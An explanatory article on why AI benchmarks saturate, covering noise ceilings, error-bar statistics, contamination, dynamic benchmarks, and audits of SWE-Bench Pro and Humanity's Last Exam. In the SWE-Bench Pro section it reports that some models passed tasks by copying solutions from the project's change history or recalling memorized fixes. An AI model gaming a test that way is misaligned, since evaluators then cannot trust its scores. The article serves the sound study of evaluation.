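# When AI benchmarks fall behind the models: rebuild the tests or accept that models are superhuman?

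## What is the problem, and what are the two responses to it?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks, a way of marking the answers, and a summary score. Researchers give every model the same test and compare the results. Newer benchmarks mostly test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In 2025 and 2026, the best of these models mastered many benchmarks soon after their release, including some whose makers keep adding new or harder tasks. One possible conclusion is that people need to rethink how they test AI. Another is that the scores can be taken roughly at face value, and the models have become better than the human experts who write the questions.

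### How a benchmark works

An invented exam question shows the parts of a benchmark. In a large population of plants that mate at random, 9% have white flowers, and only plants with two copies of a certain gene variant are white. What share of the plants carry exactly one copy? The options are 9%, 21%, 42% and 49%. The variant's frequency is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3, so the standard formula gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The answer key, which is the list of reference answers, therefore has 42%. A program compares each of the model's answers with the key. If the model matches the key on 170 of 200 questions, it scores 85%.

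Whether 85% is impressive depends on how well people do. Many benchmark makers therefore also test people and publish a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group under stated conditions. Suppose twenty doctoral students in genetics take this exam in four hours, without books or internet access, and average 70%. The model has then beaten those students' average under those conditions, but it might not beat their professors, or the same students with a textbook and a whole weekend.

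GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, is a real test of this type. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at a research group that tracks AI progress, said in the podcast Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that several experts reviewed each question. Specialists also tried questions from each other's fields, to check that a physicist, for example, would find the chemistry hard. On GPQA's Diamond subset, the experts who checked the questions scored 81.2%. The best model reached 93% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI.

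Exams also contain mistakes. If the answer key to the genetics exam is wrong on six of the 200 questions, a model that makes no errors still scores only 97%. That is the exam's noise ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get given wrong keys and broken tasks. A score of 99% would be suspicious, since the model would have had to reproduce some of the key's errors.

### What people use the scores for

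Benchmarks are most often used to compare how well models do a kind of work, and they can be useful for this even when their absolute scores are unreliable. In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs classify photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images and ran existing programs on them. Accuracy dropped by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the programs kept almost exactly the same order. The old scores were therefore a good guide to which program was best, but they overstated how accurate the programs would be on the new images. Koyejo doesn't treat this as a general law. The order can also be wrong if some developers train their models toward the test more than others do.

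The same scores, collected over years, become a record of progress, and some have affected the whole field. In 1987 a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defense research agency, showed that the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistical ones. The result helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, competed over small gains on it for decades, and still made real progress.

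Safety evaluators have a harder task, which is to use tests to rule out a dangerous ability. They might ask a model to break into a series of computer networks, from poorly defended to well defended. If it fails on the poorly defended ones, they infer that it couldn't break into the others. This gives them an upper bound, or limit, on what the model can do. They can't infer that limit if the model succeeds at every task. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026, a few weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards, the leading models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks.

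Evaluators also watch for the ability to do AI research, because a model that could improve its successors might speed up everything else. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes thorough tests of this ability as a possible early warning. It also describes the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of progress, as already saturated by August 2026. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

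### How tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its attainable maximum and their scores no longer separate them. If five models all score between 96% and 97% on the genetics exam, the differences could easily be luck, and a better model has no room to show that it is better. If all five score around 40%, people can't rank them either, but a better model could still score clearly higher. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this second case stagnation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They examined 60 widely used language benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation, measured by how close together the top scores were. Even among benchmarks released within the previous two years, about 43% were saturated, compared with about 55% of those older than five years. Because the measure considers only how close the scores are, and not how high, it can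 also count some stagnant benchmarks as saturated.

Contamination is a different fault, in which test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so if somebody posts the genetics exam online, a later model may be trained on the flower question and its answer. It can then produce "42%" without being able to do the calculation. The survey *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (2025) defines the problem as improper overlap between training and test data, and treats it as the main reason for moving away from fixed tests.

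A fixed test of that kind is a static benchmark. The makers of a dynamic benchmark replace or add tasks over time to keep it new or hard. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* argues for switching from static to dynamic benchmarks. It points out that scores on two standard tests, MMLU (which covers many academic subjects) and GSM8K (math word problems), fall sharply when somebody reorders the answer options, rewords a question or adds an irrelevant detail. Such changes should hardly affect a model that understood the material. The paper attributes the problem to the fixed question set itself, since so much of the web goes into training, and recommends generating new questions automatically.

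A question can be new without being harder. In the flower question, a program could change the share of white flowers from 9% to 16%, which makes the right answer 48%. A model that had memorized "42%" would now get it wrong, but every model that has learned the formula would still get it right. Changing the numbers therefore deals with contamination but not saturation. To separate the good models again, somebody has to write a harder question, and then another once models can answer that one.

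The AI Index reports that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. MMLU-Pro, a tougher version of MMLU with ten answer options per question, came out in 2024. Models typically scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on the original, and two models that had been one point apart on MMLU were nine apart on the new test. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the fifteen leading models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, within little more than four points of each other. GPQA lasted about two years by Burnham's estimate, which is long for a benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts, the best accuracy rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year.

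### Rebuild the tests, or believe them?

Suppose a team writes new, harder questions for its benchmark and keeps them out of the training data, but the best models still score close together at the top of the scale. What should the team conclude?

One response is to build another kind of test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that most reasoning tests use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that a human expert can do within several hours. It calls this combination obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of the three features. In an informal trial that went beyond text, Epoch's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models got around 40%, while people could probably do it in well under half an hour. New tests could also use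 much longer projects, work that only human judges can grade, or problems that no human has solved.

Rebuilding the tests is a practical response, because people still need to choose between models and decide which ones are safe to release, and they can't do either when the models' scores are identical. There also seems to be plenty left to test. Burnham argues that if somebody wants a model to do a task today, spends half a day trying to get it to, and fails, then that task could become a benchmark. The main weakness is that building a demanding benchmark takes so much money and time. It can now cost millions of dollars, and if a team spends six months on one, models will have improved by the time it finishes. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski planned MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, as a very hard test, but models had saturated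 many of its early tasks before it came out. Burnham doesn't regard even that as wasted effort, since people can still learn something definite about what models can do from a score of 100% on release day. But they can't use such a score to distinguish the next model from the last.

The team could also take the result at face value. If specialists try hard to write questions in their own field that the models will fail, and can't, the simplest explanation is that the models answer such questions better than the specialists do. The models would then be superhuman in the limited sense of being better than a stated group of people, on stated tasks, under stated conditions. It would also be unfair to blame the test every time a model passes it, because then no model could ever count as better than its examiners.

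Rebuilding the tests might eventually stop working. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a possible "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write tasks that separate the best models, supply correct answers to those tasks, or judge complicated solutions. Spending more on question-writers would not fix that. To prepare for this possibility, the paper proposes a new kind of test, in which people referee disputes over small parts of an answer they couldn't judge as a whole.

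Taking scores at face value becomes a problem when people extend them beyond the tasks in the test. The host of the Epoch podcast objects that people describe GPQA as a test of PhD-level science, yet a model can do very well on it without being able to do all of a PhD scientist's work. Burnham replies that models with high GPQA scores really are good at answering questions like the ones in GPQA. That ability is real but narrower than the ability to do science. Abilities that go together in people also don't have to go together in models. In March 2026, long after models had beaten GPQA, the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got about half of them right, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI.

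### Why both can be right

Saturation, where the top models all score near a test's maximum, can have more than one cause, which is why Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral. If the test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, the models may simply have mastered the task. If the test is too small or too shallow to register the differences between them, their similar scores hide weaknesses. Often both are true of a single test. Two models that each score 97% on the genetics exam have mastered textbook genetics and beaten the doctoral students' 70%, but the exam can't be used to tell which model is better, and it doesn't test whether either can design an experiment.

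Models can pass the human baseline before or after they saturate a test. If three models scored 75%, 82% and 90% on the genetics exam, all of them would be ahead of the students, and the exam would still separate them clearly. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that combine text with images, saturation came first. According to Stanford HAI, the four best models in early 2026 were within 1.5 points of each other, at 86.7% to 88.2%, but all were still slightly below the best human expert, at 88.6%. Knowing that a test no longer separates models is therefore not enough to tell whether they have passed the experts.

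The two responses conflict in their strong forms. One is that the tests have failed, so high scores are no evidence of unusual ability. The other is that the models are better than experts at everything that matters, so there is nothing left to measure. The more moderate dispute is about how far a result generalizes from the questions in a test to other questions of the same type, then to the daily work of a profession, and then to other professions.

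How much the dispute matters depends on who is using the score. Koyejo observes that a development team misled by a benchmark usually wastes its own time, perhaps one round of training, and can recover. When a regulator or a safety team clears a model that wasn't ready, other people bear the consequences. A company unsure about a product can run a pilot first, which a regulator often can't do. When evaluators are trying to rule out a dangerous ability, the reason for a perfect score makes little immediate difference. If a model gets a perfect score on a hacking test, they have no failures to help them estimate the limit of its ability, whether the test was too easy or the model is better at hacking than the people who built the test.

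## How can one tell that a benchmark has stopped tracking progress?

A benchmark stops tracking progress when a better model no longer gets a reliably better score. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are near the attainable maximum and chance could explain the differences between them. If chance could explain the differences but the scores are not near the maximum, the benchmark is stagnant and may start to separate models again. This happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where models' scores stayed close together until developers changed how they built the models.

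Anyone who knows the scores and the number of questions can roughly check the first condition. The second takes more work because the attainable maximum depends on how many tasks are broken, and somebody has to go through the tasks to find out.

### The saturation index

For the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the likely error in that gap:

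R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best model's score and s₅ is the fifth-best model's. Five models is the default, but the formula would work with another number. SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly how far the measured gap tends to differ from the true one by chance. R is the gap measured in standard errors. The exponential function, exp, converts R into an index S that equals 1 when the models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. In the study, an S of 0.7 or above counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or above as very high.

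On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The gap is 1.0 point and the study puts its standard error at 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is exp(−0.09), or 0.92. The study gives the same figures for four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Standard error (points) | R | Index S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
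| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models scored only about 79%, so by the study's own definition it looks stagnant. The index doesn't reflect this because its formula doesn't include the maximum possible score.

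### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The 60 benchmarks came mostly from the technical reports of major developers. Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data is public. Saturation was high in 15 benchmarks and very high in another 14, together 48% of the total. The scores come from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer the best, so some benchmarks that had a low saturation index have probably saturated since.

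In a simple comparison, older benchmarks were only slightly more saturated. The index averaged 0.51 for those under two years old and 0.60 for those over five, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a regression on several properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and the same gap between models then gives a lower S. The finding is still useful to test designers, because a longer test can separate models that are closer together.

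Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were still older on average, so the study can't fully separate the effect of age from that of expert authorship.

Two common safeguards showed no benefit. One is to ask for free-form answers instead of offering multiple choice. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 closed-ended ones of similar age. The other is to keep the test questions private. The evidence on this is much weaker because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. A plausible explanation for the result is that developers who know what kind of question to expect can train models on similar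 ones without seeing the test. Private questions would still be worth having as protection against contamination.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose the genetics exam from the previous section grows to 500 questions, and two models each score about 90%. How far apart must their scores be to show that one model is better?

The usual approach, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool the examiners could have used. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score s on n questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For this exam that is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points.

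Both scores contain this error. If the examiners test the two models independently, for instance on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(1.34² + 1.34²), or 1.9 points. To be 95% confident that the gap isn't zero, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.7 points or about 19 questions. Two equally good models would show a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Models that score 91% and 88% could therefore be equally good. Quadrupling the exam to 2,000 questions would halve the required gap.

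Now suppose that 25 of the 500 questions have wrong answers in the key, which puts the noise ceiling at 95%. A model at 90% then has only five points left to gain, and the smallest difference the exam can detect is most of that. Once a model reaches 92%, the exam can't reliably distinguish it from a faultless model, although a reader who assumes a maximum of 100% would think it had eight points left to gain.

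Giving both models the same questions improves matters, because some questions are hard for every model and some are easy for every model. Suppose model A gets 460 of the 500 right and model B gets 445. The gap is 3.0 points, too small to count if the two results are independent. But suppose the examiners compare the answers question by question and find this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
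| **A right** | 435 | 25 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 30 |

The models got the same result on 465 questions, including the 25 with a wrong key, which both failed. Only the other 35 help to show which model is better, and A won 25 of those. The standard error of the gap is now about √35/500, or 1.2 points. A's 3-point lead exceeds the 2.3 points needed for 95% confidence, so we can now conclude from the same totals that A is better.

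Miller's formula for this paired comparison is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the required gap near 90% drops from 3.7 points to 2.6. A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about the same as that of one model's own score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 gives for two similar models. Pairing allows about two detectable steps between 90% and 95% instead of one, but it doesn't raise the noise ceiling.

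A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Examiners can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart if their results are independent, and by 8 if they are paired. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. A benchmark that looks saturated may therefore still distinguish between models with better analysis, and marking answers by degrees instead of as right or wrong might help further. However, averaging doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, and it can't separate models on questions they all get right.

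### Errors that the simple formula leaves out

The required gap can also be larger than these calculations suggest, because questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for DROP tripled. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in many languages, it nearly doubled.

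A leaderboard also compares many models at once. Five models make ten pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for every pair. For five models scoring near 90% on the 500-question exam, this raises the required gap from 2.6 points to about 3.8, which cancels the benefit of pairing answers by question. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro and found that claims about their order held up only after accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

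The scores of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, also depend partly on the machine they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes internal experiments in which changing only the computing resources shifted scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models on coding benchmarks. If two companies each test their own model on their own machines, the standard error does not account for differences between the machines.

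The saturation index uses a wider margin of error than the textbook formula. For MATH-500, the formula for two independent scores gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the index gives 3.4 because it uses the square root of 500, about 22, where the formula uses 500. Under the index, a 500-question benchmark with its top five models near 90% counts as highly saturated even if their scores are spread over five points, although a gap of 3.7 points would be enough to separate two of them in an ordinary significance test. The wider margin may be a sensible allowance for grouped questions and uneven setups, but it means that the share of benchmarks on which the top five models are statistically tied could be lower than the study's 48%.

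### How auditors find the ceiling

Whether the top scores are near the maximum is a separate question from whether they differ, and the recent history of coding benchmarks shows how easy it is to get wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must write code to resolve a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project. The project's own tests determine whether the code works.

Over six months up to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, leaving about a fifth of the tasks unsolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit of tasks that models often failed found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore wasn't there, and the small gain didn't necessarily mean that models had stagnated. OpenAI also found signs that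 models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type.

The recommendation lasted five months. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 the company published an audit of that benchmark as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first went through the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews then looked at the flagged tasks:

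- AI agents examined each task inside the project's code, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code made an unclear instruction clear. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

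OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% of tasks. If a correct solution fails on all of them, the noise ceiling is about 70%.

Some of the faults are tiny. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. The audit sorted the faults into four types: tests that require details missing from the instructions, instructions that omit whole requirements, instructions that mislead the model, and tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

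This last type, a test that checks too little, lets incorrect solutions pass, whereas the other three make correct solutions fail. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share on which a correct solution might fail falls to about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents', which puts the noise ceiling nearer 75% to 77%.

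The best score, 80.3%, is still above it, which is as suspicious as it would be on the genetics exam. A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the project's solution from its training data. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a note on its SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. A model can also look the solution up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes.

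A model can also sometimes pass an unfair test innocently, by guessing what it requires. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone, where 25 of 98 tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path that the instructions didn't give and a model couldn't infer from them. Parts of the software with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one, but that still means about a fifth of attempts passed despite the hidden requirement. To check that the hidden names caused the failures, Ding removed a single name from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests could no longer run. A noise ceiling for coding tasks is therefore less strict than one for an exam with a fixed answer key. It is the score to expect from a model that does good work without inside knowledge or lucky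 guesses, and a higher score is a reason to check how the model passed.

The 30% is uncertain. The two reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed in the other 445. Tests that check too little are probably the easiest to miss, because when a model passes there is no failure to investigate. OpenAI, the auditor, also had a stake in the outcome, since its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for its own reasons, and the engineers, who judged the tasks before seeing the automated analysis, were harsher than the agents.

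### Do broken tasks change the ranking?

Broken tasks lower the highest possible score, but they don't change the models' ranking if every model fails the same impossible tasks. When Ding recalculated the SWE-Milestone leaderboard without the faulty tests, the ranking held, although scores within individual projects changed. The faulty tests had favored agents that reproduced the original names.

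The ranking is less reliable if some models can get around a benchmark's faults and others can't. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its overall index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two tests differ in more than their faults, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the faults. But it shows that the choice of coding test can decide which of two leading agents ranks higher.

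OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and didn't name a successor. It attributes many of the faults to the fact that developers wrote the task descriptions and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and never meant them to be self-contained exam questions. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Ding's results support this. On four other benchmarks, hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks whose instructions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none of those that people had screened or written to match the tests. Benchmarks written to test models can still contain errors, such as the mistakes in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam.

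Ganhotra points out that the company published its overall findings but not a list of the broken tasks, so other people can't recalculate the scores on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail listing what reviewers removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain and what the developers did about leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-Bench Pro, that subset would have about 510 tasks, about as many as the genetics exam. Two models scoring near 90% on it would again have to be almost four points apart for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, unless their developers also published which tasks each model had solved.

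## Why do benchmarks that are continually renewed fall behind as well?

The coding benchmarks in the previous section were fixed sets of tasks. Dynamic benchmarks, which keep changing, help with contamination and might have lasted longer. They still fall behind, because new questions aren't necessarily hard, and hard questions take more time and money to write as models improve.

### Three ways to renew a test

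One way to renew a benchmark is to have people write questions that current models get wrong. On Dynabench, a web platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, someone types in a text, such as a sarcastic hotel review, and sees at once how the model classifies it. If the model classifies the review as praise and other people agree that it is a complaint, the example goes into the dataset. Developers train a new model on the larger dataset, and people then try to fool that one. Each example is new, and hard for at least one model when someone writes it.

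LiveBench's makers regularly add questions drawn from sources such as recent math competitions, research papers and news articles. Models trained before this material was published can't have seen the answers, but later models may have. Math competition organizers, however, set the difficulty for human contestants and have no reason to raise it when AI models improve. Despite the new questions, LiveBench's top models were nearly tied when Akhtar and colleagues compared them.

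Renewable benchmarks also fall behind when nobody updates them on schedule. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the coding contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. According to *ODSA* (2026), a November paper that used it to test models, the latest release covers contests only up to April 2025. A model trained since then could have seen every problem in it. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' methodology page, now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy test.

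The cheapest way is to generate tasks by program. Besides changing the numbers in the flower question, a program can make the question longer, say by asking about ten genes at once. That is much more work for a person with a pencil, but a model that can write and run a few lines of code will find ten genes about as easy as one. The program can increase only the kinds of difficulty that its author thought of. (Models can write questions too, but then somebody has to check the answers.)

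Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula that separates newness from difficulty. They write a question's power to tell the best models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal and falls as the gap between them grows, because a question that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between models. Exposure, z, measures from 0 to 1 how predictable the question has become through leaks or training on similar questions.

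Suppose φ is 1 for a question of exactly the right difficulty and 0.05 for one that is far too easy. A new easy question, with z at 0, has a power of 0.05. An old question of the right difficulty that is half exposed has a power of 0.5, ten times as much. LiveBench's schedule and the flower program both lower z, but a test made of easy questions stays weak however new they are. Dynabench's method raises θ to c, but c rises again when the next model comes out.

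### What repeated rounds can and can't teach a model

Dynabench's designers also hoped that models would improve if developers trained them on the mistakes that people found. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out mathematically how much models can improve this way. They consider classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They assume that training always reduces a classifier's error on its data to some small level ε, but not to zero, and that people can find every case the current classifier gets wrong. In each round, people add those cases to the data and developers train a new classifier. After the last round, a vote among the classifiers decides each case's category.

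Suppose ε is 1%, the original data is representative, and each batch of mistakes gets the same weight as the original data. Let A, B and C be the classifiers from the first three rounds. A is wrong on 1% of all cases. Those mistakes make up half of B's training data, and B is wrong on at most 1% of that data, so it repeats at most 2% of A's mistakes. A and B are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for A and C and 0.06% for B and C. A majority vote fails only where at least two of the three are wrong, which is at most 0.11% of cases, so three rounds reduce the error from ε to the order of ε².

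Adding more rounds may not help. By the tenth, the training data consists of the original data and nine batches of mistakes, each with a tenth of the weight. A classifier with an overall error of 1% could be wrong on 10% of any one batch, so it can lose what earlier classifiers had learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems the error never falls below the order of ε², no matter how many rounds people add or how they weight the batches. Their simulations on two popular datasets suggest that progress can stall in practice too. A more elaborate design, which runs several of these processes and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but is much harder to organize.

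This is a different failure from running out of hard questions. The theorem covers what models learn when developers train them on the collected mistakes, whereas the makers of tests such as LiveBench try to keep their questions out of training. It also assumes that people can always find a model's mistakes, however rare these become. That is in doubt for the best current models, so the theorem can't explain why writers run out of questions those models get wrong.

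One of the results can apply to any benchmark whose makers keep the questions that models fail, whether or not anybody trains on those questions. If some of the reference answers are wrong, a correct model will appear to fail those questions, so the makers will keep them. Shirali and colleagues show that the dataset then fills up with wrongly labeled questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

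Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult academic questions, including $5,000 for each of the best 50. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. According to the project's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, 13,000 of over 70,000 submissions passed the filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut these to about 6,000 candidates, and the final public exam has 2,500 questions.

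The early scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's paper in *Nature*, acknowledges that this was partly by design, since the organizers had removed the questions that models could answer. It also warns against reading much into small gains near zero, because some of them come from lucky guesses.

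The filter also lets questions with wrong answer keys through more easily than good questions. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100 questions, had wrong answer keys. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all 2,100 would pass a filter that stopped more than four-fifths of the other submissions. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, who would have to catch them by hand.

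Many errors seem to have got past the reviewers too, although people dispute how many. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, argued that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions closely and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. It also discarded 11 questions, some because they contradicted themselves or were too vague to have a single answer. If 16% of the reference answers were wrong throughout the exam, its noise ceiling would be about 84%. But the paper selected text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate could be different elsewhere.

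Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the exam's 2,500 questions. Only 668 passed on both wording and answers, and the team repaired some of those that failed. They warn that faulty questions can bias scores and distort comparisons between models.

### The rolling version

After the criticism of the answer keys, the organizers said they hoped to revise the exam continually, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. They then started HLE-Rolling, a separate copy that they update with corrections and new questions. Its stated purpose is to give researchers a test to move to when models reach the original's noise ceiling. The Center for AI Safety released the latest version on September 17, 2026, after a year of corrections with help from outside experts. The organizers had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set.

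Corrections raise the noise ceiling, and they can continue as long as experts are willing to check answers. Replacing easy questions is harder to sustain. The organizers have a private set of questions, collected along with the public ones, that they describe as equally difficult. If the replacements come from this set, only the questions that newer models still happen to fail will be useful, and each generation of models will leave fewer of them. The organizers also use the private set to check whether developers have trained their models too closely on the public questions, so every question they move out of it weakens that check.

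Changing the exam also makes progress harder to track. Suppose a model gets 1,375 of the 2,500 questions right, or 55%. The organizers replace 250 questions that it can answer with 250 that it can't, and its score drops to 45%. They then correct the answer keys for 250 other questions that it had answered correctly but been marked wrong on, and its score returns to 55%, though the model hasn't changed. To compare it with next year's models, all of them have to be run on the same version of the exam.

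Scale AI's leaderboard still ranks models on the original exam and has no scores for HLE-Rolling. The best score on the original was 46.4% in a list from May 1, 2026, and 54.8% by the fall. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but they took somewhat longer on this leaderboard.

The benchmark still separates the leading model from the rest, but it doesn't separate the models just behind it from one another. The next five all score between 44.3% and 46.5%, and they share second place under Scale Labs' ranking rule, which counts one model as better than another only if their margins of error don't overlap. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which analyzes 29 models' answers to 428 questions, similarly warns that differences between the strongest models may be noise.

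HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organizations, provides the closest thing to a current score on a cleaned-up exam. When Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October in place of the original, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

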